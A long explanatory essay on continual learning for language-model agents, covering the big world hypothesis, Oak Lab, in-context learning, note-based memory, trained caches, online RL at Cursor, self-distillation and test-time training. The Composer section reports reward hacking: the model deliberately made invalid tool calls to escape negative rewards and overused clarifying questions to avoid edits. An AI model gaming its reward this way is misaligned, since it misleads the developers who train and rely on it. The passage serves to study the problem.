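In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to state the hypothesis mathematically. They treat an agent as a small machine running inside a larger computation. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that turn black or white according to fixed rules, where some patterns can work as computers. An agent like this is always smaller than its environment, so making it larger never removes the limit.

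They then give the agent an unusual goal, which they call interactivity. Roughly, the agent tries to behave in complex ways that it can nevertheless predict from its own past. They estimate interactivity over a stretch of future steps as

interactivity ≈ total squared error of a frozen predictor − total squared error of a predictor that keeps learning

If the frozen predictor's errors add up to 50 and the learning predictor's to 20, interactivity is 30. If the agent stops learning, the two predictors are the same and interactivity is zero. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent with this goal does worse if it stops learning, and that its finite capacity limits how well it can do.

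The goal directly rewards the benefit of learning, so unsurprisingly an agent must learn in order to achieve it. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with an ordinary goal, such as delivering parcels. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent that can sustain a given level of interactivity can learn any behaviour that requires that level or less. The case for continual learning in ordinary tasks would depend on this speculation or something like it.

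In another experiment, an agent observed only its own actions and tried to keep its interactivity high. A deep network with a standard non-linear operation, ReLU, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable pattern. A deep network without that operation did not collapse. Its actions resembled a slowly changing wave, and adding layers raised its interactivity considerably. An agent can therefore have a reason to keep learning but be unable to do so with the kind of network that most deep learning uses.

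### Oak Lab

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that the lab works from the big world hypothesis and quotes Sutton's announcement, in which he calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". The lab's long-term goal is a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

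In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton objects to the term "continual learning" because "all learning is continual", which should make the adjective unnecessary. Sutton also estimates that language models make up roughly a quarter of intelligence, a figure that depends heavily on how one defines intelligence. Sutton is more optimistic than most of the field about catastrophic forgetting, calling it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a training method Sutton helped develop.

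The lab shares its name with an agent design that Sutton describes in *The Oak Architecture* (NeurIPS). Every part of the agent learns all the time, and the agent also learns a separate learning rate for each weight. It builds up more abstract knowledge in five steps. A robot in an office, for example, first constructs a feature of its experience, such as whether a door is open. It then sets itself the subtask of opening the door. Third, it learns an option, which is a way of acting that achieves the subtask. Fourth, it learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will end up and what will happen along the way. Finally, it uses the model to plan, treating "open the door" as a single step rather than hundreds of small movements. It can then build further features from the results.

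Developers put most of a language model's knowledge in before release, while an Oak agent would have to work out its own concepts from its stream of experience and keep revising them. It could form concepts that no training set contained, but it would also have to learn a great deal that language models get from text.

Oak Lab's first research post addresses a small part of this plan. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI*, Sutton and Javed argue that standard training adjusts all the weights in response to each error, so a network learns noise along with real patterns. They present NetworkIDBD, a version of IDBD for neural networks, which gives credit selectively to signals that predict something. In their tests, it learned the real pattern where standard training failed. The method learns from each moment of experience as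 it arrives, without storing or replaying it, and Oak Lab expects this to cut computing and energy use by orders of magnitude. The tests support the claim about noise, but their scale is far below that of a trillion-parameter agent. They also don't test whether an agent that starts with little knowledge can catch up with one trained on most of the internet.

### Does it have to be the weights?

An Oak agent would learn by changing its weights, but the theory behind it doesn't require that. In every example so far, the agent's behaviour only needs to depend on its experience. For instance, an agent can handle the swapped options by keeping a tally of its last 100 results and following a fixed rule for when to switch.

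The ideal Bayesian agent extends this objection to the general case. It starts with a probability for every way the world might be, revises these probabilities after each observation, and picks the action with the best expected results, including the value of what the action will reveal. It solves Feldbaum's problem exactly, and it does so with a single fixed rule that turns a growing history into an action.

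Suppose the agent knows that one of the two options pays with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.4, but not which is which. Each success of the first option multiplies the odds that it is the better one by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. If the odds start even, seven successes and three failures bring them to 1.5⁴, or about five to one. If the options also have a 0.001 chance of swapping at each step, the agent changes its probability *p* that the first option is better to 0.999*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*) before the next observation, so that it never becomes too certain to notice a swap. This agent will respond to new evidence for as long as it runs, without anyone having to change its rule.

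A frozen language model could work in a similar way, with its weights as the fixed rule and its context and notes as the history. Researchers have trained networks that learn through their memory while their weights stay fixed. Even the formal model of Lewandowski and colleagues allows for this. Their agent has fixed rules for acting and for updating its internal state. They suggest treating that state as the network's parameters, but a notes file would also fit the definition. Gradient descent is also a fixed rule applied to changing numbers, so whether an agent has "changed" depends on which part of it we call the rule, as in Abel and colleagues' definition.

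One argument that the weights do matter is that no real agent is an ideal Bayesian. MIRI points out that an agent can keep every possible state of the world in mind only if it is larger than its environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, cannot run on any computer. A real agent has to leave possibilities out. The Bayesian agent above assumes that the options swap at random, so if they began to take turns paying out, it would never work out the pattern. If such assumptions are built into a network's weights, further training could correct them, while more notes might not help.

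This is a good reason to want weights that can change, but it doesn't prove that they must change. The network's structure and training method also contain assumptions, which gradient steps don't alter. A fixed rule can also be very flexible. For example, a computer processor's circuits never change, yet it can run any program that fits in its memory. Experiments are needed to find out how closely a frozen model resembles a processor in this respect.

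A real agent also has limited capacity, so it can't keep and reread its whole history. A context window of a million tokens holds only about four megabytes of English text, far less than the weights of a large model. An archive of notes can be bigger than both, but the model can read only as much of it at a time as fits in the context window.

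## How a model with frozen weights can still learn

A neural network can learn much as the ideal Bayesian agent does. The network's weights serve as the fixed rule, and its activations hold the beliefs. Activations are the numbers a network computes from its input during a forward pass, so they change with the input even when the weights don't. The idea dates from around 1990, and in 2016 two groups used it to train agents that learn from rewards.

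### Learning from rewards

Both groups used recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time and carry a set of activations, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained one on randomly generated bandit problems. At every step, the network received its last action and the resulting reward as input. It kept its hidden state throughout each problem and started the next problem with a blank one.

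The training algorithm adjusted the weights to increase the total reward over a whole problem. Since the best option differed from one problem to the next, a network that always chose the same option did badly. A network could do well only by trying several options and using the results to choose better later, so training gradually produced weights that made it do this. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as slow learning in the weights and fast adaptation in the hidden state.

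Duan and colleagues then tested the trained network on new problems. With ten options and 100 tries, it collected 83.5 rewards on average, while random choices collected 49.9. The Gittins index, a method designed to make the Bayes-optimal choice, collected 82.8. With 50 options and 500 tries, the network collected 438.9 rewards and the Gittins index collected 463.7. But when Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, it did as well as the index. The shortfall therefore came from the reinforcement learning and not from a limit on what fixed weights can do.

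Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained similar networks and switched off all weight updates before testing them. One of their experiments resembles Feldbaum's dual control problem. The agent had five tries and eleven options. One option paid 5 and nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which option paid 5. The trained agent chose the eleventh option first and then the option that paid 5 on the other four tries, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the other options in turn until one paid 5 would have earned 11 on average.

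In another experiment, the odds changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others, and the agent could tell which only from its rewards. Its choices fitted a model with a higher learning rate in the fast episodes. Sutton's IDBD algorithm adjusts learning rates with an explicit formula, but this network had learned to adjust its own, and it did so while its weights were fixed.

The learned procedure also depends on the training problems. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of options whose chances of a reward always added up to 1, so a failure of one option was evidence for the other. These networks did worse on pairs with unrelated chances, where that inference is wrong.

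### Why training has this effect

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain the effect using Bayesian statistics. Suppose each training sequence consists of ten tosses of a new coin, whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1. The network has to predict each toss. Among all the sequences that start with heads, heads, tails, the next toss is heads 60% of the time, because coins that favour heads are more likely to start that way. The usual loss, −ln *p*, is therefore lowest on average if the network predicts heads with probability 0.6 after this start. The same reasoning applies to every other start, and the best prediction is always

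(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

This is the Bayesian answer, and training leads the network towards it although nobody has programmed in Bayes' rule.

To make these predictions, the network needs to store only how many heads and tails it has seen, so heads then tails should leave it in the same state as tails then heads. Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on this task and plotted its hidden states, which nearly formed the grid of counts that the theory predicts. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on a range of prediction and bandit tasks. The trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal ones, and the internal states of the two kinds of agent were similar enough for one to approximately simulate the other.

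The theory assumes that the new problem is of a kind that appeared in training. It also doesn't guarantee good predictions on sequences longer than those in training, so a network trained on sequences of ten tosses may predict the thousandth toss poorly.

### In-context learning in language models

Most language models are transformers, which use attention instead of a hidden state. For every token, each attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and adds up their values, giving more weight to closer matches. This lets an example near the start of a prompt affect an answer thousands of tokens later.

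For a time, a popular theory was that attention learns by doing gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains two examples of a rule, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, followed by the input 3. An ordinary program could start with *y* = *wx* and *w* = 0 and take one gradient step on half the average squared error. With a learning rate of 0.2, the step gives *w* = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4)/2 = 1. The program then predicts 3, which is halfway to the right answer of 6.

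A simplified attention layer can produce the same prediction without storing *w*. Each example's input is its key, its output is its value, and the query is 3. Multiplying each key by the query gives scores of 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. Multiplying each value by its score and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, which a fixed factor of 0.1 scales to 3.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved the general version of this result. They also found that simplified one-layer networks arrived at matching weights when trained on random regression problems. They suggested that language models might learn in similar ways but expected their findings to explain only part of the process.

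Later work weakened the theory. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained deeper, standard transformers on regression and examined the prediction after each layer. The predictions improved much faster than plain gradient descent allows, at about the rate of Newton's method, which also accounts for how the slope of the error changes. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. A modified form of gradient descent can also reach this speed, so the result is evidence only against the plain form.

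Moreover, these networks had trained only on regression, whereas language models train on ordinary text. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) compared in-context learning in the language model LLaMa-7B with gradient descent on the same examples. Changing the order of the examples in the prompt changed the model's answers, but gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains a hypothesis.

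*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that for every context, there is a change to the weights that would have the same effect on the output. Suppose attention passes on the number 3 when the prompt has no examples and 4 when it has some, and the next layer multiplies this number by a weight of 2. The examples raise the output from 6 to 8. Removing them and raising the weight to 2⅔ would also give 8. The actual weights stay the same, however, and the size of the equivalent change depends on the token the model is processing.

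None of this shows whether a model is learning something new from its context or recognising something it already knows. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied this question with small transformers. Their training sequences moved among ten states, and each sequence followed one of *K* sets of transition probabilities. When *K* was small, the network used the context to identify the set and then recalled its probabilities from the weights. This method needs little context but fails on a new set. When *K* was large, the network found earlier visits to the current state in the context and used what had followed them to predict the next state. This method also works on sets that never appeared in training. For some intermediate values of *K*, the network learned the general method first and lost it with further training.

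A frozen network can learn a new pattern from its context if its training was varied enough. But a language model that writes a good tax letter after seeing two examples may have already learned how during training. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, still describes the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question.

### How much memory a context takes

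While a transformer generates text, the software keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, compares the size of this cache with the size of the weights for Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta. Each token of context adds 320 kilobytes to the cache. The model has 80 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, with 128 numbers in each. At two bytes per number, this comes to

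80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes = 320 KB

The model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each and trained on 15 trillion tokens. The storage in the weights per training token is therefore

70 billion × 16 bits / 15 trillion ≈ 0.075 bits

Since 327,680 bytes is about 2.6 million bits, the cache uses about 35 million times as much storage per token as the weights do.

If this model could handle a context of a million tokens, the cache would be about 328 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes of the weights. If six months of office work came to 100 million tokens, the cache would need about 33 terabytes, and each user with a different history would need a separate one. Patel reasonably concludes that a cache can't keep growing as a model learns from more users. Patel also argues that people compress what they learn, and that this helps them generalise.

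The comparison measures storage, so it doesn't show that a model learns 35 million times as much from a token in its context as from one in its training data. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so identifying one of them takes only about 17 bits. Software could rebuild the cache from the text and the weights, so the cache contains no information that they lack. It is large because it holds the results of calculations in a form that is quick to use. The figure of 0.075 bits is an average, and doesn't measure how much the model learned from any particular token. Training data is repetitive, and once a model has stored the fact that Paris is in France, another mention of it needs no extra storage.

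The size of the cache also depends on the model's design. In Llama 3 70B, groups of eight queries share a key and a value. Without this sharing, the cache would be eight times as large. Other designs make it even smaller than Llama's.

### From experience to a note

External memory takes up much less space because it stores text. A 100-word note takes up about 600 bytes on disk. On Llama 3 70B, it would need about 43 megabytes of cache, but only while it is in the context window. An agent that learns from notes has to write them, choose which to keep, retrieve the right ones and apply them. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe how their system, Spark, does this for customer service agents at a simulated bank.

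The agent writes its notes after each conversation, once it has received feedback. A note has the form "when the customer does this, then do that". The system doesn't save anything the agent tries to write during the conversation, because the agent may be confident but wrong.

The system selects notes automatically. Filters reject malicious or worthless notes, and a note that repeats an existing one becomes supporting evidence for it. Later, the system removes outdated notes and tries to resolve conflicts between the rest.

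Each note includes a question that an agent might ask when it needs the information, so that an agent with a similar question can find the note by searching. In the experiment, the software reminded the agent to search but never added a note to its context automatically, so a useful note had no effect if the agent didn't look for it.

Finally, the agent has to apply the note by recognising that the rule fits the current customer and following it. This step depends on in-context learning. The note can last for years, but it affects the model only through the activations produced when the model reads it.

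### An experiment with customer service agents

Tablan and colleagues tested Spark on 97 banking tasks. In each task, the agent talks to a customer played by another language model and can search about 700 policy documents. It succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the right state. The agent attempted each task four times, and it tried all 97 once before repeating any.

Tablan and colleagues compared three versions of the agent. The first had the policy documents but no memory of earlier conversations. The second was told after each conversation whether it had succeeded, and could write notes about it. The third was also shown the correct sequence of actions after each failure. They ran all three with Mistral Large but skipped the second with Claude Sonnet 5 to save money. They also gave each model the finished notes that the other had written from corrections. The table shows the share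 of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | No memory | Notes from verdicts | Notes from corrections | The other model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

The improvement came after the first attempt, as expected if the notes caused it. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 of the 97 tasks on its first attempt and 23 on its fourth, while Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. Mistral Large did better with Sonnet 5's notes than with its own, probably because Sonnet 5 had solved more tasks and Mistral Large had those notes from its first attempt.

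The notes helped the agent when a similar situation came up again but didn't make it better at banking in general. By the time the agent first attempted one of the later tasks, its memory held lessons from most of the earlier ones, yet first attempts went no better than without memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because each task depends on its own rule. They argue that the agent wasn't just looking up answers to tasks it had already seen, because the customer behaves differently each time and the agent has to work out which rule applies. They add that the notes also helped a different model, but that model faced the same 97 tasks, so its improvement doesn't show that the notes help with new ones.

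Even on repeated tasks, the agent often failed after being given the correct actions. Without memory, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks. With corrections, it solved 22 of these at least once. On the other 62, it received the correct actions after its first failure and then failed three more times. The results don't distinguish failures to find a note from failures to apply it.

The three researchers work for the company that makes Spark, and they ran each condition only once. The feedback was always correct, which is unlikely in a real bank. Still, the experiment shows that a frozen model can improve at recurring tasks by learning from its mistakes, and that a better model benefits too.

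### Trained caches

Another kind of memory stores keys and values directly, in a much smaller cache optimised by gradient descent. Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced these caches in 2025 and called them Cartridges. To make one for a set of documents, the model first generates practice conversations about them. Training then adjusts the numbers in the cache, while the model's weights stay frozen, until the model's predictions with the cache match its predictions with the full documents in its context. The software can then load the Cartridge in front of a user's question in place of the documents.

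On Llama 3 70B, 100,000 tokens of documents would need about 33 gigabytes of cache, while a Cartridge the size of 2,000 tokens would need about 0.66 gigabytes. An agent could also make Cartridges from records of its own past work, which would let it learn from experience.

Making a Cartridge takes much more computation than writing a note, so it is worthwhile mainly for material the model will use many times. A Cartridge works only with the model it was made for, because the keys and values have to fit that model's layers. Text notes can move between models, as they did between Mistral Large and Sonnet 5. If a document contains a mistake, the developer has to fix the document and train the Cartridge again, because nobody can find the corresponding numbers in the Cartridge and correct them by hand.

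### Where these memories fail

Adding more to a context can make a model worse at using what is already there. Patel quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying this may happen when developers train a model on short contexts and then serve it with long ones. Summarising old text keeps the context short but loses information. Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana, who found that summarising lost 60% of the facts in a context and silently dropped some limits on the agent's behaviour. An agent could therefore lose a user's instruction never to email customers directly.

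A large collection of notes has similar problems. Notes about situations that look alike can interfere with each other, and correcting one note may leave others that depend on the same fact out of date. If a bank raises a transfer limit from $500 to $800 and the agent corrects one note, three others may still give the old figure. When situations look alike but need different actions, Tablan and colleagues tell the agent to combine the rules into one note that explains how to tell the situations apart.

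Bad notes can also do more lasting damage than bad answers. If an agent misunderstands a policy and writes down its mistaken version, it may repeat the mistake for months. Some safeguards can make this worse. In the banking experiment, the agent labelled rules "verified" when feedback had confirmed them, and its instructions prohibited it from contradicting or weakening those rules. That was sensible because the feedback was always right, but if a supervisor gave a wrong correction, the same instruction would stop the agent from fixing the error.

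Patel doubts that notes can teach new skills, and compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by passing notes from student to student. Each student tries the instrument for the first time, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next. However good the notes become, each student is still a beginner, because much of playing well depends on control of the breath and fingers, which is hard to put into words.

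The analogy is strongest for skills that the model lacks entirely. A language model that joins a company usually knows how to write code or answer customers, but needs to learn how that company does things. It is more like an experienced saxophonist learning a new piece, who can use a note such as "slow down before the second page". Agents can also save some procedures as working code instead of describing them in words, as Voyager does in Minecraft.

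Another advantage of text is that people can read, correct and delete it. In Spark, agents can also add to notes and report unhelpful ones, which then rank lower in later searches. This makes notes easier to control, but it doesn't answer Patel's objection about skills. Activations can hold skills that nobody has put into words, as in the agents that learned to adjust their own learning rates. A trained cache might preserve some of these skills between sessions, but then people couldn't read or correct what the agent had learned.

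## Updating the weights of a model in service

Notes and Cartridges both leave a model's weights unchanged. Developers can also update the weights while the model is in service. Usually, one copy answers users while another trains on the results, as in nightly retraining, but developers can load the new weights much more often than once a night. The service then trains and works at the same time, although its weights stay fixed during any one answer.

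### Serving one copy and training another

AI laboratories already use this arrangement for reinforcement learning before they release a model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI computing, describes a loop in which one copy of the model, the generator, attempts tasks, and a trainer calculates new weights from the scored attempts and sends them to the generator. A developer can run the same loop on a product if users supply the tasks and the software turns their reactions into scores.

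The copy of the model that serves users needs only forward passes, while the one being trained also has to store gradients and other numbers for each weight. This takes much more memory, so running both on one machine would slow down the answers.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the loop for code completion. Users accept or reject each suggestion, the trainer updates the model, and the software sends the new weights back to the coding tool to collect more reactions. Finally, the developer runs an A/B test, giving some users the new model and others the original, and keeps the new one if users accept more of its suggestions.

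### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor, the coding-tool company, first used this method on Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next change to the code. Tab runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

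0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The model learns when to show nothing, so it doesn't need a separate filter for bad suggestions.

The calculation behind each update assumes on-policy data, meaning data from the same version of the model that is being trained. Suppose Tab offers long suggestions 80% of the time, users reject most of them, and training then lowers the share to 20%. The old records consist mostly of rejected long suggestions, so further training on them would keep discouraging long suggestions even though the model now makes far fewer. The records also contain little about the short suggestions that the model now usually makes, so Cursor has to release the new version to find out how users react to them. In 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the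 next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30. So programmers got about as much useful help with fewer interruptions.

### Cursor's Composer

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains that developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. They can simulate a computer fairly accurately, but the person directing the work is much harder to simulate. Training on real sessions removes the error that comes from simulating that person.

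Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor's software turns the users' reactions into rewards, which the trainer uses to calculate a change to all the weights. Cursor then runs the new checkpoint through tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day and keep the data on-policy or nearly so.

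In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users wait, fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest. If users had previously kept 80 edits out of 100, a relative increase of 2.28% would bring that to about 82. The post gives no margins of error. Staying in the code is also probably close to what the reward measures, so the test provides little evidence about faults that users don't notice.

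The training also produced two cases of reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what the score is meant to measure. In one, Composer, which uses tools to read files and run commands, learned to deliberately make invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because Cursor at first threw away any example that contained one. If success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the chance of success is 20%, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.6, while an invalid call never enters the training data. Training made failed attempts less likely, and since the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, invalid calls became more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

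In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made and there was no penalty for code it didn't write. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking too many questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of edits.

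Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also easier to catch, because users who need working code will complain. This only works for faults that users can see, and a security flaw can go unnoticed in a program for months. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so an edit with such a flaw would stay in the code and count as a success.

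For a customer, Composer's training is effectively live weight updating, since work done in the morning can affect the model's behaviour in the afternoon. But it learns one shared objective from many users, not each user's job. If one firm always wants dates written as day, month, year and another wants the year first, their corrections push the same weights in opposite directions. Each correction is also a tiny part of a batch of billions of tokens, which must be large because the rewards are noisy. In March 2026 Cursor was exploring versions for particular organisations or types of work, which would reduce this problem but leave less data for each version.

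As of early December 2026, no leading laboratory appears to have released a general-purpose model whose weights are updated while it is in service. In 2025, Cursor's Tab team noted that most other providers released a new model only every few months. Anthropic still promises that the weights behind a given model ID never change, which rules out live updates under the same ID. Laboratories can use records of customers' work to train the next version, but this periodic retraining doesn't change the model already in service.

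### Learning from a demonstration

A company that wants to teach a model the company's way of working might have a hundred examples rather than billions of tokens. Supervised fine-tuning would train the model to copy an expert's exact words, which may be very different from how the model would answer. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) instead use the fact that a model can often solve a task after reading a demonstration, and train it to do the same without one.

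The model plays two roles. As the student, it sees only the question *x*. As the teacher, it also sees a demonstration *c*. The student writes an answer *y*, and training brings its probabilities closer to the teacher's by reducing

loss = average of ln[*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*)]

The average is over the student's own answers, so the data is on-policy. Suppose a user wants a hotel, and the model must choose between a flight tool and a hotel tool. The student gives the hotel tool a probability of 0.2, while the teacher, having seen a similar request, gives it 0.9. The loss is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.36. If training raises the student's probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.31, and it reaches zero when the two probabilities match. Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results by comparing the two sets of probabilities in the opposite direction.

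On a set of tool-use problems, a model with 7 billion weights solved 42% alone and 100% with demonstrations, so with demonstrations it could serve as a good teacher for itself. A second test was whether the model could learn new facts from about 200,000 tokens of articles on natural disasters in 2025. After continued pretraining on the articles, it answered 9% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after fine-tuning on questions and answers and 89% after self-distillation. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, self-distillation reached 98% and fine-tuning reached 80%. A model that could read the right article before each question answered 91% of the direct questions and all the indirect ones correctly.

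Self-distillation therefore trains a model to do without a text much of what it can do with the text in its context. It can't help much where the model fails even with a demonstration. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion weights, but four percentage points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion. It took about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long. The student also sometimes learned unwanted patterns, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text..." when there was no text.

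These experiments used good demonstrations that the researchers had collected in advance. Users rarely supply those, but they do complain, and programs produce error messages. A related method, *Self-Distillation Policy Optimization* (SDPO), uses such feedback. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) explains that SDPO's teacher sees information like an error message instead of a correct answer. The student can then learn from the model's own corrected view of the mistake.

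### Reusing experience

A laboratory can have a model try the same task eight times and compare the results, but a model in service usually gets only one attempt at a customer's complaint. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin et al., 2026) describes a system that learns from such single attempts. It stores each conversation and its score in a replay buffer, a collection of recent examples from which the trainer draws at random, so one conversation can contribute to many updates.

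The trainer changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen model. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the adapter has two smaller tables, 4,096 by 32 and 32 by 4,096, whose product is added to the original. This takes about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. One graphics processor serves the model while another trains the adapter, and the software loads each new adapter without stopping the service. An update took 5 to 10 seconds and a conversation took 30 to 60, so training kept up easily.

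Fallah and colleagues tested the system on 100 scenarios in which a model with 8 billion weights, the defender, had to obey a set of rules. Another model had three attempts to make the defender break a rule, and adapted its attacks as the defender improved. An automatic checker scored each response. The scenarios came in five groups of 20, and the researchers saved a checkpoint after each group. They compared several training algorithms with a frozen model and with a version that kept the checker's feedback in its context. The table shows how often the defender obeyed all the rules.

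| Method | Groups it had not yet reached | All groups, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | Not measured | 27.2% |
| Feedback in the context | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| SDPO (self-distillation) | 61.2% | 75.2% |

The results on groups of scenarios the model had not yet reached are better evidence of learning than the final scores, which include scenarios it had trained on. Even on these groups, the model trained with self-distillation succeeded more than twice as often as the frozen model. So training on dozens of conversations can improve a model, at least when they all involve the same kind of task and a program can score every response.

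Self-distillation ended at 45.3% when each example stayed in the replay buffer for only one update, and at 75.2% when examples stayed for up to 50. REINFORCE++, which learns only from the scores, improved from 31.2% with one update to 43.9% with 25. It collapsed with 50 because the stored responses came from versions of the model that were too different from the current one.

PPO, for example, limits this problem by comparing the probability of each token now with its probability when the model wrote it. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.10 at the time and now gives it 0.12, the ratio is 1.2, and PPO stops using that example to raise the probability further. Cursor has enough data to discard old examples, but a system with 100 conversations has to reuse them and accept some of the risk.

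The comparison with in-context learning is less informative. The context held up to 20,000 tokens of raw feedback on past attacks, and the software deleted the oldest entries first. Unlike the banking agents' notes system, it didn't select useful lessons or combine them into general rules. Better notes might have narrowed the gap.

### Changing weights while reading

Test-time training changes some weights during a single input, so it doesn't need a second copy of the whole model. *Select-TTT* (2026) traces the idea to the early 1990s, when researchers proposed "fast weights" that would change as the network ran and serve as a memory. A model using this method might read a long contract in pieces. After each piece, it adjusts its fast weights to better predict the text it just read, then reads the next piece with the adjusted weights.

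*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo et al., 2026) adapts the method to existing language models. Each layer of a transformer contains a block called an MLP, which processes every token separately. The adapted version turns the last table of weights in each MLP into fast weights and leaves the rest of the model alone, so developers can add it without training a model from scratch.

Updating a model's weights in service is attractive mostly for speed and memory on long texts. With ordinary attention, the work of generating each token grows with the length of the text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a model that keeps the time per token constant by compressing the text into its weights, starting from weights chosen by meta-learning. At 128,000 tokens, it was 2.7 times faster than full attention. Models also often overlook facts in the middle of a long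 context. To reduce this problem, *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) proposes writing the user's prompt into fast weights before the model starts its answer.

Changing all the weights this way would take too much computation. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) calculates that one gradient step over a text takes about as much computation as generating 1.2 times as many tokens. For a contract of 100,000 tokens, that equals 240 answers of 500 tokens each. The step would also make the cached keys and values out of date, since the old weights produced them. The paper's method therefore changes only the weights that compute queries, which leaves the cache valid.

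Much of the research still uses small models. For example, *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights. The models could find, with over 90% accuracy, a password hidden in a text eight times longer than those in training. This tests memory within one text, and the changes to the weights normally disappear afterwards. A developer could save these changes, but would then have a separate set for each user.

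### Models that write their own training data

In all these methods, people decide how the model learns. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let the model make some of these decisions. Their system, SEAL, gives the model a passage and prompts it to write a "self-edit", such as a list of facts that follow from the passage. SEAL then trains an adapter on the self-edit with ordinary gradient steps.

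Before the model can do this well, it has to learn what good training material looks like. SEAL uses two nested loops to teach it. In the inner loop, the model writes several self-edits for a passage, and each one produces a different updated model. SEAL then tests each updated model with questions about the passage, without showing it the text. In the outer loop, SEAL trains the original model to write more self-edits like the one that led to the best answers. The paper reports two rounds of this process, each with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage.

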